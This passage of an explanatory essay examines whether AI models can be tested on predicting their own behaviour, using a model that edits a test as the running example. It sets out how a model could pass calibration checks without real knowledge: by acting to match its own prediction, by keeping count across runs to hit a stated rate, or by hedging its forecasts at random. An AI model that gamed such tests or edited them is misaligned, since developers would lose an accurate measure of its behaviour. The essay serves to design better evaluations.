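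Suppose f(p) is the probability that a model does something after stating a probability p of doing it. If f has no jumps, it has at least one fixed point, where f(p) = p, because f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1. There can be several, as when a model never edits the test after stating 0% and always edits it after stating 100%. Both predictions would then pass. If a model treats every stated probability as an instruction, f(p) = p everywhere and no prediction can fail.

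Asking for the prediction in a separate conversation makes f constant, because the stated number isn't in the acting instance's context. The only fixed point is then the rate itself. To test whether seeing a prediction would change the model's behaviour, the developer can show the acting model a prediction of 10% in a random half of the runs and 60% in the rest. The first model in the table would edit the test in 35% of runs when shown 10% and in 60% when shown 60%. The second would edit it in 35% of runs when shown 10% and in 10% when shown 60%.

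Separate conversations don't remove the expectations a model forms while acting. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, study agents built from models that learned to predict what others do. In one example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. The model learns from players who choose at random, then picks the moves it would expect from a winner. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, so two thirds of winners started with a heart. The model therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always win if it started with a diamond. In effect, it expects its later moves to be as random as those of the players it learned from.

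Retraining the model on its own games fixes this. The share of games it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining leads to the best strategy in the limit. But each round changes how the model plays, which makes the previous record outdated. A model that has learned from its first set of games that it starts with a diamond a third of the time now does so half the time.

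Fine-tuning a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar trained each model on its own measured rates, those rates moved by about 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B and 4 points in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The developer therefore has to measure the behaviour again after training, and may need several rounds before the predictions match it.

### Can an agent predict a choice it is still making?

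The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that an agent can't assign a probability to an option while deciding whether to take it. Levi's slogan for this is "deliberation crowds out prediction". White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* explains the argument using the example of someone deciding whether to get out of bed. Suppose they think they will probably stay in bed, and take this as a reason to get up. If the reason persuades them, they are no longer likely to stay in bed, so the reason no longer holds. As long as they see the choice as open, they must also see themselves as free to overturn any prediction about it.

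Joyce and Hájek defend such probabilities. Joyce agrees that "I will probably do this, so I should" is a bad argument. But he sees no need to ban the probabilities, because an option's expected value depends on what would happen if the agent took it, not on how likely the agent is to take it. The essay *Does deliberation limit prediction?* replies that some agents care about the predictions themselves. Its example is Bob, who does whatever a machine gives less than a 50% chance, and nothing else. The machine predicts Bob with 99% accuracy when he doesn't see its prediction, but no prediction it shows him can be right. His f jumps from 1 to 0 at 50%, so it has no fixed point.

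White accepts the argument about staying in bed but points out that it applies only to the choice the agent is making now. People can sensibly predict their later choices and plan around them. Someone who expects to say something hurtful to their mother on the phone may have good reason not to call. A model that predicts a future run in a separate conversation is not deciding whether to edit the test, so the dispute doesn't affect that design. It does matter if the developer interrupts a run to ask for a probability just as the model is choosing.

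### Passing by acting on the prediction

An agent that remembers its prediction can pass the test by making its behaviour match. This is easiest for predictions of 0% or 100%, where it only has to do the same thing every time. To match a prediction of 10%, it has to act at random with the right probability or keep count across runs.

A model that can see its earlier runs could keep count and make its behaviour match a prediction of 10%. If it did this by making exactly two edits in every batch of 20, the results would be too regular. Independent runs at 10% give exactly two edits in 29% of batches, so the chance of this happening in ten batches in a row is about four in a million. A developer who looks only at the average would miss this pattern and conclude that the model is perfectly calibrated.

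A promise that the model keeps can be more useful to the developer than an accurate forecast, especially if the promised rate is 0%. But the model may behave differently in conversations where it hasn't made the promise, so the developer should also measure the rate there.

### Passing without knowing anything

A forecaster can also become calibrated without influencing the behaviour or knowing what produces it. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) describe forecasting as a game in which Nature picks the outcomes and the forecaster picks a method. A forecaster that can't randomise will always do badly on some sequence of outcomes, but one that randomises can bring the stated and observed frequencies as close together as it likes.

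Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, state the result using a calibration score, C. For each probability p that the forecaster states, C includes the squared difference between p and the observed rate in the rounds with that forecast, weighted by the share of all rounds in which p was stated. C is the sum of these terms. Some randomised method ensures that, for every sequence of outcomes and every ε > 0, C is below ε with probability greater than 1 − ε in the long run.

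Their proof starts from an easier game in which Nature has to reveal its strategy first. The forecaster could then work out the probability of each outcome and state it, rounded to the nearest permitted value, so its score would be close to zero. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, going first is no disadvantage in a finite game of this kind if both players can randomise. The forecaster must therefore have a randomised strategy that does equally well without knowing Nature's strategy.

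*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) explains how such a method can work: the forecaster chooses each prediction so that the new error will tend to offset its old ones. Suppose there have been two more edits than predicted in the rounds where it stated 30%, and three fewer in the rounds where it stated 40%. It now states 30% with probability 0.6 and 40% with probability 0.4. An edit would make the 30% record worse or the 40% record better, and a run without an edit would do the reverse. If each change is weighted by the size of the existing error, the expected gain and loss nearly cancel whether or not there is an edit. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because it corrects the past record rather than predicting the next run.

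The result requires the forecaster to see each outcome before its next prediction, and to make predictions over many rounds. Known randomised methods guarantee an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, and Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that this is the best possible rate in general. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds, and 20 rounds are unlikely to be enough.

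The outcome also must not depend on the number the forecaster has just drawn. If it does, the acting model can behave like Bob and edit the test exactly when the stated probability is below 50%. The same sequence defeats any forecaster that doesn't randomise. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) traces this result to David Oakes and Dawid. Foster and Hart avoid the problem with a weaker definition of calibration that groups nearby predictions. A forecaster could then alternate between 49.9% and 50.1% against Bob, who would act half the time, so the combined record would look calibrated.

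A stricter test won't necessarily stop an ignorant forecaster from passing. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that if a test ends after a fixed number of rounds and passes every correct forecaster with probability at least 95%, an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can also pass with probability at least 95%. His result covers the betting tests if the developer fixes the betting rules and the number of runs in advance.

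One way around the theorem is to compare forecasters. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart that checks whether each forecaster is calibrated in the rounds where the others stated particular probabilities. An ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing this test. Another way is to use the limits on a forecaster's computation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only if it can factor large numbers.

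The developer can also withhold the feedback. A model that states 10% once, or states probabilities for 40 different situations before the first run, has no past errors to offset. But the developer then again needs assumptions about how the runs are correlated, which the sequential tests did not require.
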